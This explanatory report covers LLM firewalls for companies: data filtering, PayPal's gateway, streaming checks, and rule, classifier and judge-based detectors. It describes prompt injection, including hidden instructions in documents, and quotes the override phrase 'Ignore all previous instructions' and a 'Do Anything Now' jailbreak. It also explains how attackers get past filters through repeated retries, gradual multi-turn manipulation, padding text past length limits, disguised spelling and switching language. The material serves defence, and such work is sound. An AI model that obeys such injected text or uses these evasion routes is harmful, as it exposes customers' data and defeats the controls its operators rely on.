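# LLM firewalls and in-line data controls: how they filter, anonymise and check access, and how well they work in companies

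## What is an LLM firewall, and what is it meant to stop?

An LLM firewall is software that an organisation puts between its people or applications and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It inspects the text going to and from the model, and can pass that text on, alter it or stop it. Vendors also sell it as "guardrails". The firewall works in-line, meaning that it acts while a request is under way, whereas reviewing logs afterwards can only show what already happened. Organisations usually run it on a gateway, the server through which they route their model calls. Each detector inside the firewall is called a filter.

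Most of the difficulties turn up in quite ordinary requests. Suppose an adviser at a bank types this into the bank's AI assistant:

> Draft a reply to Maria Lindqvist (account 30458812, Uppsala), who is unhappy with the 1.4% fee on her late husband's pension transfer, and check it against our fee policy.

The adviser has done nothing unusual, but the sentence contains a customer's name, account number and town, and reveals that she is a widow with a complaint. All of this is personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person.

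### Where the adviser's data can go

The assistant is a fairly simple program built around a model. It combines the adviser's words with some standing instructions into a text called the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and displays the answer. This exchange is called a model call. If the bank rents its model from an outside company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the call sends Mrs Lindqvist's details outside the bank.

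The model has never seen the bank's fee policy, so the assistant searches the company's documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. This step, called retrieval, means the prompt now also contains internal text that the adviser has not read and may have no right to read. Text can also leave the company before anyone asks a question, because this kind of search often relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, points out that a company using an outside provider's embedding service has to send that provider the full text of its documents.

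An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as search, e-mail or databases. Given the adviser's request, it might look up the account, compare the fee with the policy, write the letter and send it.

So the data can end up with the model provider, and it can come back to the adviser mixed with material from other files. It can also be stored in logs. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, lists the input, the answer, the tool calls and the retrieved passages as things an organisation may want to record. For the passages, it recommends storing identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of a text) instead of the words, because a log of the complete prompt is another place data can leak from. The data can also reach other people. The letter may quote another customer's figures, or the provider may make a mistake. Cloudflare recounts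 that in March 2023 a bug at OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users parts of other users' conversations.

### The four problems

Companies buy the layer for four reasons, and the adviser's request can be made to illustrate each of them.

Staff leak confidential data when they include it in prompts to an outside model. Security teams have long called the countermeasure data loss prevention (DLP), which means detecting sensitive data as it leaves an organisation and blocking or altering it. FINOS describes a version for language models, in which a filter removes or "anonymises" private details before the text reaches the outside model. Vendors often use "anonymise" to mean replacing details in a way the organisation can later reverse.

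An assistant can show people internal material that they should not see. An adviser's search for a fee policy might return a memo about planned fee rises, or the complaint file of a customer whom the adviser does not serve. Whether the adviser may see these depends on their entitlement, the recorded right of a given user to see a given document, record or field. Training raises a related difficulty. In a conventional banking application, users can reach records only through the code's fixed operations. Molteni explains in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* that a model's training data becomes part of the model, which makes it extremely hard to control what a given prompt will bring out.

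Prompt injection is hostile text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. A user can type it directly. In the indirect form, it arrives inside a document, e-mail or web page that the model reads, so the adviser could trigger an attack by asking for a summary of a customer's letter. Molteni gives the example of a job applicant who doctors a CV to influence the software that screens it.

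An LLM's answers can break company policy even when there is no attacker and all data is where it should be. For example, the draft to Mrs Lindqvist might promise a refund that the bank does not give. FINOS (2026) gives two similar hypothetical cases. In one, a compliance chatbot cites a clause that does not exist to declare a type of transaction exempt from reporting. In the other, a customer-service assistant gives investment advice when its licence covers only general account information.

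### Three parts

In TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, Omdia analyst Rik Turner divides the layer into three parts. A prompt firewall scans what the user enters before it reaches the model. A retrieval firewall handles what the assistant fetches from databases. A response firewall reviews the model's output before the user sees it. In the adviser's case, the prompt firewall would catch the account number, the retrieval firewall would hold back the memo on fee rises, and the response firewall would stop the unauthorised refund.

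The division shows where to look, but the parts are not equally able to detect problems. An account number has a recognisable form, but a wrong statement about a fee looks just like a right one, so a filter has to know the policy to tell them apart. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert similarly says in the same article that, without context, a firewall has no way to identify misinformation planted in a model.

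### How it differs from older firewalls and from a model's own refusals

The term "firewall" comes from network security. Network firewalls filter traffic by port number and protocol. Attackers hid attacks in web requests that looked valid at that level, so vendors developed the web application firewall, which inspects the content of requests. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) presents prompt injection as the next attack in this progression, one that existing web application firewalls cannot effectively detect.

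Molteni compares language models with a banking website, which accepts a short list of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer. The bank secures the site by controlling that list. Language models accept free text, so there is no list to control, and an attack need not resemble any earlier one. Molteni's employer, the network company Cloudflare, nevertheless built its LLM firewall as an extension of its web application firewall. The LLM firewall sits in the same place and scans each request in the same way, but it has to interpret free text.

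The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can do real harm. In SQL injection, an old attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Developers can largely prevent this by sending the site's own command and the user's data to the database separately. Current language models enforce no such boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. If the NCSC is right, a prompt injection filter makes a successful attack less likely but cannot rule one out, which is a good reason to ask vendors for the measured rate at which attacks get through.

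Commercial models are also trained to refuse some requests, but this can't replace a firewall in the adviser's case. By the time an outside model could refuse her prompt, the details have already left the bank. The model also hasn't been trained on the bank's fee policy or a list of who may read what. The bank could write its rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant sends with every request, but FINOS advises against this because users can easily get round such instructions and get the model to reveal them. A common alternative is to run a second model that only sorts prompts and answers into categories such as injection or abuse. The firewall can still use the first model's refusals, since a string of stock refusals may be a sign that somebody is probing the system.

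### From Samsung to a crowded market

Demand for these controls dates from early 2023, when staff began pasting work into public chatbots. Amazon was warning employees about it as early as January. In the best-known case, at Samsung, one employee uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT for help with a faulty database and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes written, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023). Samsung's emergency measures included a limit of 1,024 bytes per question, about one long paragraph, according to Dark Reading. At the start of May it banned such chatbots, then clarified that the ban was temporary and promised to build its own. JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly barred ChatGPT too (Fortune, 2023).

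The fear was that OpenAI could train its models on what people typed in. Gordon describes material going from Samsung to OpenAI, but doesn't identify anyone who received it after that. The Samsung case is therefore evidence that staff will send out confidential data when a tool is useful enough, but it is weak evidence about what happens to the data afterwards. Dark Reading cites a study by Cyberhaven, a data-security company, which found that many workers at its clients were also pasting in source code, client data and regulated information. One executive had pasted in his company's strategy document to get slides made.

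Products followed within weeks. On 4 May 2023 Arthur (2023), an AI-monitoring company, announced what it called the first firewall for LLMs, in a trial version for selected customers. Its listed uses included guarding against personal data leaking out of a model, malicious prompts, injection through retrieved web pages, and offensive or false answers. Eleven days later Cloudflare (2023) added controls over the data that staff send to generative AI services. A larger group of products came in 2024, with Cloudflare's Firewall for AI on 4 March, Securiti AI's LLM Firewall on 30 April (SecurityInfoWatch, *Securiti AI launches context-aware LLM firewalls to secure genAI applications*, 2024), and Nightfall AI's Firewall for AI on 22 May (SiliconANGLE, *Nightfall AI introduces ‘Firewall for AI’ to enhance security*, 2024). Some of these products did less than their names suggested. At launch, Cloudflare's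 could limit the rate of requests and scan answers for things like card numbers and access keys, but the part that judges prompts was still in development.

The size of the market in 2026 depends on what is counted. Gartner (2026), the research firm, puts spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion for the year and forecasts almost $4.8 billion for 2027. Nearly half of the 2026 figure is in a category labelled "other". The three segments closest to LLM firewalls are AI application security ($508 million), which protects the applications a company builds, AI usage control ($433 million), which governs what staff do with other companies' AI, and AI gateways ($251 million). Together they come to about $1.2 billion, and even that includes a good deal of testing and inventory software. Narrower counts in the TechTarget article run from $30 million (IT-Harvest) to $260 million for 2025 (360iResearch).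 Dell'Oro Group, whose forecast appears in IT-Online's *AI systems security spend* (2026), expects the market to grow from essentially zero to nearly $8 billion by 2030, while Gartner expects spending to be close to that level in 2028. With estimates this far apart, the safest conclusion is that demand is rising fast, which is not evidence that the filters work.

*A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) counts more than a hundred products that protect or monitor prompts, model traffic and retrieved content, and finds that larger firms have already bought more than one in ten of all the AI security products it catalogues. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such deals over 18 months, together worth more than $2 billion. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. In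 May 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026) also completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes AI gateways. Akamai, Cloudflare and Proofpoint also sell products, and specialists such as HiddenLayer, Lasso Security and Zenity remain on the 2026 list in Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings*.

### How to measure whether a filter works

Suppose the bank tests a filter for customer data on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 really contain such data.

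| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains customer data | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 items, 100 of which should be caught, and flags 120 items, 80 of them correctly. Recall is the share of items that should be caught that the filter does catch (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (80 of 120, or 67%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags (40 of 900, or 4.4%).

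Any one of these measures can mislead if a vendor quotes it alone. A filter that flags every prompt, for example, has perfect recall. Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If only 1 prompt in 100 contained customer data, the same filter would meet 100 such prompts in every 10,000. It would flag 80 of them, along with about 440 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 15%. There is also a trade-off between recall and the false-positive rate. In Cloudflare's 2024 design, every prompt gets a score from 1 to 99, with 1 the most likely to be an injection, and the customer decides at which score to block. A stricter cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more of the advisers' harmless prompts.

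A fourth measure, the attack success rate, is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim despite the defence. If testers try 50 injections and 6 of them get the assistant to disclose a customer's record, the rate is 12%. This rate can be lower than the share of attacks that get past the filter, because the model may ignore an injection that the filter missed.

### Accident and adversary

The Samsung engineers pasted in their material unaltered, without trying to get around any control. Most of the trouble in companies is probably of this kind. Akamai's *AI Usage Control* cites a Gartner finding that, through 2027, the large majority of unauthorised AI transactions will come from employees breaking internal policy rather than from attackers. However, Akamai sells such controls, and breaking policy also includes deliberate evasion, such as the adviser who, after a block, types the account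 number out in words because the letter has to go today.

An attacker can see what the filter stops, change the text and try again. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. OWASP recommends rate limits partly to slow this experimenting. An attacker can also spread the attack over a conversation. Turner says that many current firewalls judge each prompt on its own and so may miss a gradual manipulation in which no single message looks bad.

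A filter's recall on ordinary staff prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it stops someone who rewrites every blocked attempt. A filter that performs very well against injection attacks may still fail to recognise "Lindqvist" as a surname.

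## What happens to a request on its way through the gateway?

PayPal, the payments company, runs its own gateway between its staff and applications and the language models they use. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow a request from end to end. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, and it handled about 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day across more than 100 models. PayPal employees wrote the paper, which gives far more detail about how the system is built and how fast it runs than about how much sensitive data it catches.

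Without a gateway, each team connects to each model vendor separately. Every application holds its own vendor key and follows its own rules on data and logging, and nobody can add up the spending. PayPal tried an off-the-shelf proxy, a server that relays requests. It routed calls well enough, but at the time it did not support live voice calls, permissions tied to a person's identity or enforceable budgets. Much of what PayPal built therefore concerns money and convenience rather than secrecy.

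Suppose the bank's assistant sends its calls through a gateway like this one. The prompt now contains the adviser's request about Mrs Lindqvist and some passages from the fee policy.

### Identity and model permission

The gateway holds the whole prompt while a separate control service decides what to do with it. The first step is to identify the caller, who presents an internal credential, never a model vendor's key. Developers have personal credentials, and each business application has its own. A platform shared by many people can instead obtain a short-lived signed token that names the person using it. The platform can't make up the name, because PayPal's token service takes it from the company's single sign-on.

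If the bank's assistant presents an application credential, the gateway can identify the assistant but not the adviser using it, and PayPal's rules about which people may use which models do not apply. If the assistant presents a signed token, the gateway can identify the adviser too. Either way, the gateway does not check whether this adviser may read Mrs Lindqvist's file, because it controls access to models, not documents.

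The control service then looks up the requested model in a registry that lists every model PayPal supports, with its location and price. Administrators can open a model to some parts of the company or close it to others. Each rule names a leader rather than a team, and applies to everyone below that leader in the reporting chain. When a team moves, its permissions move with it. Someone who asks for a forbidden model gets the same "not found or not available" reply as for a model that doesn't exist, so callers can't use error messages to discover models in limited release.

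### The data check

PayPal's gateway checks prompts for personal data only for uses whose data classification requires it. Each use has its own policy, because some tolerate more false alarms than others. The check combines pattern rules with a detection model that considers the surrounding words, since whether a number is sensitive can depend on the sentence it appears in. Both run inside PayPal's own network, so the vendor receives nothing until the check has finished.

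A policy can block the prompt, redact it or pseudonymise it. Blocking would leave the adviser without a letter. Redaction would produce a letter that doesn't name the customer, and it can also spoil the task, as in Sasidharan and colleagues' example of a model that has to apply an age rule to a masked date. Pseudonymisation would replace the customer's details with invented ones, including an account number in the same format, before the prompt goes to the vendor, then restore the real details in the answer. The gateway keeps the originals only while the request lasts. PayPal considers this option well suited to conversation.

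The paper acknowledges that detection is probabilistic and that the check reduces exposure without guaranteeing protection. It reports no recall or false-positive rate and does not give the share of PayPal's traffic that goes through the check. That share depends on someone classifying each use correctly and on the application adopting the check through its configuration and a flag in its requests. The paper also describes no filter for prompt injection, and it lists "further safety and quality controls" as work in progress. Of the problems companies buy firewalls to solve, this gateway mainly addresses confidential data leaving in prompts.

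### Out to the vendor and back

Once the prompt has passed, the gateway obtains the vendor credential that the call needs. The assistant never holds that credential, so a leak of its configuration file would not give anyone access to the vendor. The control service also applies spending and rate limits. A small filter inside the proxy then translates the request into the vendor's format, so the bank could switch vendors without rewriting its assistant.

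The answer comes back in fragments. The same small filter translates each one as it passes and counts the tokens. By default no fragment waits for an outside program, which keeps the answer fast but leaves its wording uninspected. If the draft promised Mrs Lindqvist a refund that the bank does not give, the promise would reach the adviser unchecked. Uses that pseudonymise data are an exception, because the gateway has to process the answer to restore the real details. Sasidharan and colleagues do not describe it checking those answers for anything else.

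At the end, the control service calculates the cost of the call, and the gateway writes a usage record listing the caller, model, token counts, cost and outcome. PayPal's first version sent these records through an in-memory queue, which silently lost entries when it filled up, a server shut down or a user disconnected early. Now the proxy itself writes an entry for every request, including those that the gateway rejects or that break off halfway. The records contain no prompt text, so an investigator could learn which application called which model and when, but not whether Mrs Lindqvist's name was in the prompt. For that, the bank would need the separate log of data-check events.

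### Rules as data, and shadow mode

Early versions of PayPal's gateway had vendor choices written into the code, so every new model required a software release. PayPal now stores models, prices and rules as data that administrators can edit. A separate open-source policy engine, Open Policy Agent, evaluates the rules. The gateway gathers the facts (who is calling, which model, how much they have spent), the engine returns a decision, and the gateway carries it out. Because the engine changes nothing itself, PayPal can test a rule on made-up callers or preview the effect of an edit. When PayPal replaced its old engine, it ran both side by side to check that their decisions were identical.

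This arrangement covers access, spending and rate limits. The data check has its own settings for each use.

Storing rules as data also means that one edit can easily break something for the whole company. PayPal validates every change, requires approval for many of them, and has the gateway refuse to start on an invalid configuration. It also introduces new controls in shadow mode, in which the gateway evaluates a rule against real traffic and logs the decision but blocks nobody. This is particularly important for budgets, because a new monthly cap counts money already spent that month and could lock some people out immediately.

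Sasidharan and colleagues describe shadow mode for budgets, trial programmes and new controls in general, without mentioning the data check, but the method also suits filters. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers it as "detect mode", and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using it to analyse errors before the filter goes live. The bank could run a filter this way for a month and count how many harmless letters it would have blocked. Finding out what the filter missed is harder, because the log lists only what was flagged, so somebody would have to read a sample of the prompts that it let through.

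A filter in shadow mode protects nothing, and an administrator can leave one there by accident. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that when an administrator adds Google's filter, Model Armor, to a project as a baseline, it starts in inspect-only mode and doesn't block anything until the administrator runs a further command.

### When a check cannot run

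Every check will sometimes be unavailable, and somebody has to decide beforehand what happens to the request. A check that fails closed refuses the request, while one that fails open lets it through. PayPal made this choice separately for each component:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| The control service is down | The gateway rejects it |
| The access rules return an error | The gateway denies it |
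| The data check cannot finish | The gateway does not send it |
| The spending rules return an error | The gateway denies it, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
| An update to the rules fails to load | It proceeds under the last good version |
| The metrics service is down | It proceeds as normal |

The first few rows fail closed because a rule that lapses during an outage can't be relied on. Losing some statistics, however, doesn't justify stopping thousands of people from working. When a gateway fails closed, a fault in it can halt AI work across the company. PayPal reports 99.999% availability by its own measure, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year.

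Google Cloud chose the opposite for Model Armor when it runs inside Google's model platform. If the filter is unreachable, returns an error or isn't available in the region, the platform skips the check and continues with the request. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and answers. This may be the right choice for a recipe chatbot, but a bank that relies on the filter to stop account numbers from leaking would probably prefer an error message.

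Filters differ in how they handle text that exceeds their length limit. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the filter has skipped any content above 4 MB since September 2025. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter in production use that rejects prompts over its length limit, about 2.1% of its traffic. Skipping long texts is riskier if there is an attacker, who can easily lengthen a text to get it past the filter.

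### The 4 milliseconds

PayPal's gateway adds a median of 4 milliseconds to a request, and no more than 11 milliseconds to 99% of requests. Sasidharan and colleagues measured this on two small servers handling more than 2,200 requests a second, with a simulated model that always took 110 milliseconds to respond. The figures barely changed when they doubled the load or the number of servers.

The benchmark covered authentication, model lookup, the vendor credential and the rewriting of the request, but not the data check or any processing of the answer. Because the simulated users shared one credential, the control service could authenticate them from memory. The paper acknowledges these limits and adds that overhead in production depends on which features each use has turned on. The 4 milliseconds is therefore roughly the time needed to route a request, without filtering it.

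Other systems give an idea of how much delay a filter adds. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small classifier that judges whether prompts are safe, took a median of 41 milliseconds on one graphics processor in one of its fastest versions, but the slowest 1% of prompts took at least 326 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* aims to keep 90% of its model calls below 100 milliseconds, excluding network time. Neither is a detector of personal data like PayPal's, so these figures are only rough guides, but they suggest that filtering adds at least ten times as much delay as routing.

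Whether users notice the delay a filter adds depends on how long the model takes to respond. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o in which the first words arrived after 0.55 seconds on average. A filter that adds 41 milliseconds would lengthen that wait by about 7%, which few people would mind, but one that adds 326 milliseconds would lengthen it by more than half. Delays also add up when a company runs several filters one after another instead of at the same time.

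### Why streaming makes answers hard to check

Language models write one token at a time, and most chat programs stream the text, displaying it as it arrives. In NVIDIA's test, turning streaming off raised the average wait from 0.55 to 3.68 seconds.

A filter, however, often needs the end of a sentence to judge its beginning. Suppose the draft to Mrs Lindqvist starts "We will refund the fee". The next words might be "if our review finds a mistake", which the bank's policy allows. A filter that blocks the draft at "fee" would then stop a good letter, but one that waits may let an unauthorised promise through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the same dilemma for harmful content. According to *FreoStream* (2026), filters that work on partial text often block harmless answers on sensitive subjects and miss harmful ones that an attacker has coaxed out of the model.

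The safest approach is to hold the answer back until it is complete, so that the filter has the full context, but then the adviser can't start reading while the answer is being generated. Bifrost, a commercial gateway, does this when it uses Google's Model Armor to check answers.

A compromise is to check the answer in pieces and release each piece once it has passed. AWS's filter does this by default (*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). NVIDIA's guardrails library can also do it, collecting 200 tokens at a time and rereading the last 50 tokens of the previous piece so that the filter can understand sentences that cross the boundary (*Output Rail Streaming Configuration*). Smaller pieces reach the user sooner but need more checks, each with less context. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) check every token before release.

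Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, and they therefore release the answer in sentence-sized pieces. Their filter checks each piece while the model writes the next, so most of the checking time adds no delay. They estimated the delay by replaying answers of about 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with a filter that took 36 milliseconds per check. Stopping the model for every check added 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36 milliseconds, for the final piece. The gain shrinks with very fast models. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote pieces faster than the filter could check them, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

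Averaged over five test sets, the filter caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, which would cut them off midway. Such detection rates can overstate how well a filter works. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that in typical test collections nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a filter can score well by judging the question alone. Yu and colleagues built one of their five sets to include answers that turn harmful gradually. On that set the filter caught only 55% of the harmful answers in the first sentence, but 90% by the second. All five sets concern generally harmful content, and a wrong promise about a pension fee may be much harder to spot.

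The fastest option is to show the text at once, check it in the background and cancel the answer if the filter flags it. FINOS describes a version in which the application also removes the text already on the screen, and notes that this leaves a brief window of exposure. NVIDIA's library shows text before checking it by default, and the user may receive 200 tokens, enough for a short letter, before the first check runs. NVIDIA's speed test also used this setting, so its 0.55-second result does not measure how fast streaming is when the filter checks each piece before the user gets it.

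A filter that cancels an answer midway also can't correct the part already sent without the user noticing. FINOS's *AI Firewall Implementation and Management* gives the example of a bank customer who asks about a recent transaction. The model's answer contains the full account number, and the firewall cuts it to the last digits. This only works on text the customer has not yet received, so AWS does not support masking of sensitive data when its filter runs in the background.

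Showing the adviser's draft first and cancelling it later may be good enough to guard against an unauthorised refund, because the adviser reads the letter before sending it. It is a poor choice if the answer might contain another customer's details, or if it goes directly to a customer or to a program that acts on it.

### Where else the checks can sit

FINOS advises financial firms to filter data wherever it crosses from one trust zone to another. The filtering starts with documents that a company sends out for embedding, because ordinary security tools can't inspect them afterwards. FINOS's *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation* requires validation of user questions, retrieved passages and tool results before they reach the model. *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation* requires the same for answers before they reach users, applications or plugins. PayPal's gateway, which has an optional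 check on prompts and doesn't inspect answers by default, would not meet the output requirement. Nor would some commercial products with their default settings. For example, Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which connects Kong's gateway to the AWS filter, checks only the input unless an administrator changes the setting.

A gateway can't cover all of these points, because it handles only the calls a company routes through it. If the adviser opens ChatGPT in a browser and pastes in the customer's complaint, the bank's gateway never receives the text. Companies therefore also put checks in other places, each covering different traffic.

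| Where the check sits | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company gateway | Calls that the company's applications send through it, to any vendor | Public chatbots in a browser, programs that call a vendor directly |
| Web proxy | Connections from the company network to known AI services | Unlisted services, laptops elsewhere, models running on a laptop |
| Browser | Typing and uploads to selected chatbots | Other browsers and devices, calls made by programs |
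| Library in an application | Whatever that application passes to it | All other applications |
| Model provider's filter | Calls to models on that provider's platform | Other vendors' models, and sometimes files or streamed answers |

Browser controls are meant to catch the pasted complaint. The Hacker News' *Inline Data Protection* (2025) reports that Microsoft built one into its Edge for Business browser to stop staff from typing sensitive data into services such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Inline data security controls (DLP) for more unmanaged GenAI apps* (2025) describes an extension to more chatbots and to file uploads. It works only in Edge on Windows devices that the employer manages, so it doesn't cover an adviser who switches to a personal phone.

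Web proxies have wider reach but provide less detail. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that they match traffic against a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications and can't be used to discover any others. A proxy also can't distinguish an approved application from an employee's private script if both call the same vendor. *SlotGuard* (2026) points out that a proxy may be able to read encrypted traffic only if the company installs its own trusted certificate on each machine, which changes whom the machine trusts. It describes such proxies as well suited to being a last line of defence.

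Libraries such as NVIDIA's run inside the application, where the developer can check the user's words and the retrieved passages separately before combining them into one prompt. The weakness is that every team has to install the library and configure it properly. PayPal built its gateway to end the uneven governance that results.

The model provider's own filter takes the least work to set up, but its coverage can be narrow. According to Google Cloud's comparison of the ways to run Model Armor, the filter covers only text, only Gemini models and only non-streaming answers when it runs inside Google's model platform. At a gateway, it covers models from any vendor on any cloud. Inside the platform, it can block a prompt but can't mask it and pass it on, so the adviser would get a refusal instead of a redacted draft. Because the filter there belongs to the outside company, it acts only after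 Mrs Lindqvist's details have left the bank, as a model's own refusals do.

That objection applies to rented gateways too. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that encryption usually ends at the gateway, so its operator can read the prompts, credentials and answers. It cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers for model calls, which found malicious code inserted into returned tool calls and one theft from a digital wallet that the researchers had set up. Banks don't buy these routers, so this is weak evidence about established vendors, but their gateways have the same technical access to the traffic. Running the gateway in-house, as PayPal does, keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but it also puts the credentials for every model vendor in one place, which Sasidharan and colleagues list first among the system's limitations.

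## How does a filter recognise a forbidden prompt or answer?

*SoK* (2025), a review of research on defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules), divides these defences into rules, trained classifiers and language models that act as judges. It also sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model writes its answer, how much text they judge at once, whether they work on a model that the company can only reach remotely, and whether they give reasons. A bank that rents its model can't inspect the model's internal workings, so it has to rely on filters that read the text going in and coming out.

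The choice of technique largely determines what a filter costs and which mistakes it makes. Suppose someone in the bank's fraud team types this:

> For our staff training, explain step by step how this phishing e-mail tricks customers: "Your account is locked. Ignore all previous instructions from your branch and confirm your password here."

Phishing means using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The request is harmless, but it contains words a fraudster would use and, by coincidence, the best-known phrase in prompt injection.

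### Pattern rules and word lists

The simplest filters compare the text with a list of words or patterns. A pattern, or regular expression, describes a set of strings, such as "ignore", then up to three other words, then "instructions". Rules are very fast. The rule stage in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) took less than a millisecond. A rule also shows exactly which words triggered it, so the firewall can remove them and let the rest through.

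The difficulty is that the same words can be innocent or hostile. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, publish a set of rules with a weight for each, which makes it possible to work out what would happen to the fraud team's request. These are some of the weights:

| What the rule looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| An order to ignore or override earlier instructions | 3.6 |
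| Text posing as a system or developer message | 3.1 |
| Encoding, disguised spelling or other evasion | 2.8 |
| A new role for the model ("act as…") | 1.2 |
| A harmful subject such as malware or phishing | 0.9 |
| "Step by step" and similar, if stronger evidence is present | 0.4 |
| A research, teaching or defensive context | −1.2 |

The request scores 3.6 for "ignore all previous instructions", 0.9 for "phishing" and 0.4 for "step by step", for a total of 4.9. The training context does not lower the score, because the discount does not apply when the prompt contains an override or a harmful subject. Without that condition, any attacker could lower the score by adding "for research". One of the paper's real jailbreaks, which tells the model to act as "Do Anything Now" and bypass all restrictions, scores 4.8, so any cut-off that blocks it would also block the fraud team's request.

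Removing the quoted e-mail lowers the request's score to 0.9, but a prompt in the paper that asks the model to play a criminal and describe how to carry out a text-message phishing attack also scores 0.9. Akinrele and Gowda use the total score as one signal among several and as a record of why a prompt looked suspicious, which seems the right use for it.

Rules miss any wording their author did not foresee. Akinrele and Gowda's program removes invisible characters before matching, which defeats one common trick, but it would need another rule to catch "1gn0re". Its override patterns cover English and German, so an override attempt in Swedish would score zero.

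### Small trained classifiers

To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of prompts labelled harmless or hostile and train a model to tell them apart. The model gives each new prompt a score, usually between 0 and 1. The kind that needs the least computation counts words and short runs of letters, giving more weight to those that are rare in the collection. Majhi and colleagues' fastest classifier of this kind took 3.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Small neural networks, which use word order and context, took 24 to 49 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

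A classifier that counts words can't distinguish an order the fraud team gives from one it quotes. Whether it flags the request depends on whether its training examples included enough harmless text about phishing. A neural network could learn the difference, but it may also learn to rely on particular words. Akinrele and Gowda cite research on "over-defence", in which neural detectors flag harmless prompts because they contain words such as "ignore" or "system".

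Classifiers tend to miss attacks unlike those in their training data, though misspelling alone may not fool them. Majhi and colleagues disguised their test prompts with swapped letters, digits and invisible characters. A classifier that counts words and short groups of letters lost little accuracy, probably because changing one letter affects only a few of those counts. A neural network with two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did much worse.

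### A second model as judge

A company can also give a second language model the text and a written policy, and ask whether the text breaks the policy. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard popularised a version of this in which the policy is a list of risk categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets each company write its own policy. It reads the policy with every request, so staff can change the rules without retraining the model, and it shows the reasoning behind its verdict, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

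The bank's policy might let staff analyse fraudulent messages that others have sent, but not write new ones. A judge with this policy could allow the fraud team's request and block a follow-up asking for a more convincing version of the e-mail. The word weights can't express this distinction, and a classifier would need many labelled examples to learn it.

A seven-billion-parameter guard model took 418 milliseconds per prompt in Majhi and colleagues' tests, more than a hundred times as long as the fastest word-counting filter. A judge model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict takes even longer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends such judges when the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when developers don't have enough examples to train one, or when good, explainable verdicts matter more than speed.

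A judge can't reliably enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. It also can't tell from the text alone whether the person asking works in the fraud team or has stolen a colleague's login. The bank could partly solve this by giving the fraud team's application its own policy, as PayPal does for its data checks. A judge is also open to injection because it reads the attacker's words in the same prompt as its policy, so the NCSC's point about the missing boundary between instructions and data applies to it too.

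### Guard models available in 2026

Companies don't have to build these detectors themselves, because developers publish guard models, which only classify prompts and answers. The largest is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest.

| Guard model | Parameters | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | 147 million (one version) | Scores the text directly, for safety and privacy |
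| GLiGuard | 300 million | Scores all its categories in a single pass |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (NVIDIA) | 4 billion | Writes a verdict, with reasoning if switched on |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | Writes a verdict using a list of risks in its prompt |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | Scores how well hidden parts of the conversation fit each verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion (smaller version) | Reasons from a policy that the company writes |

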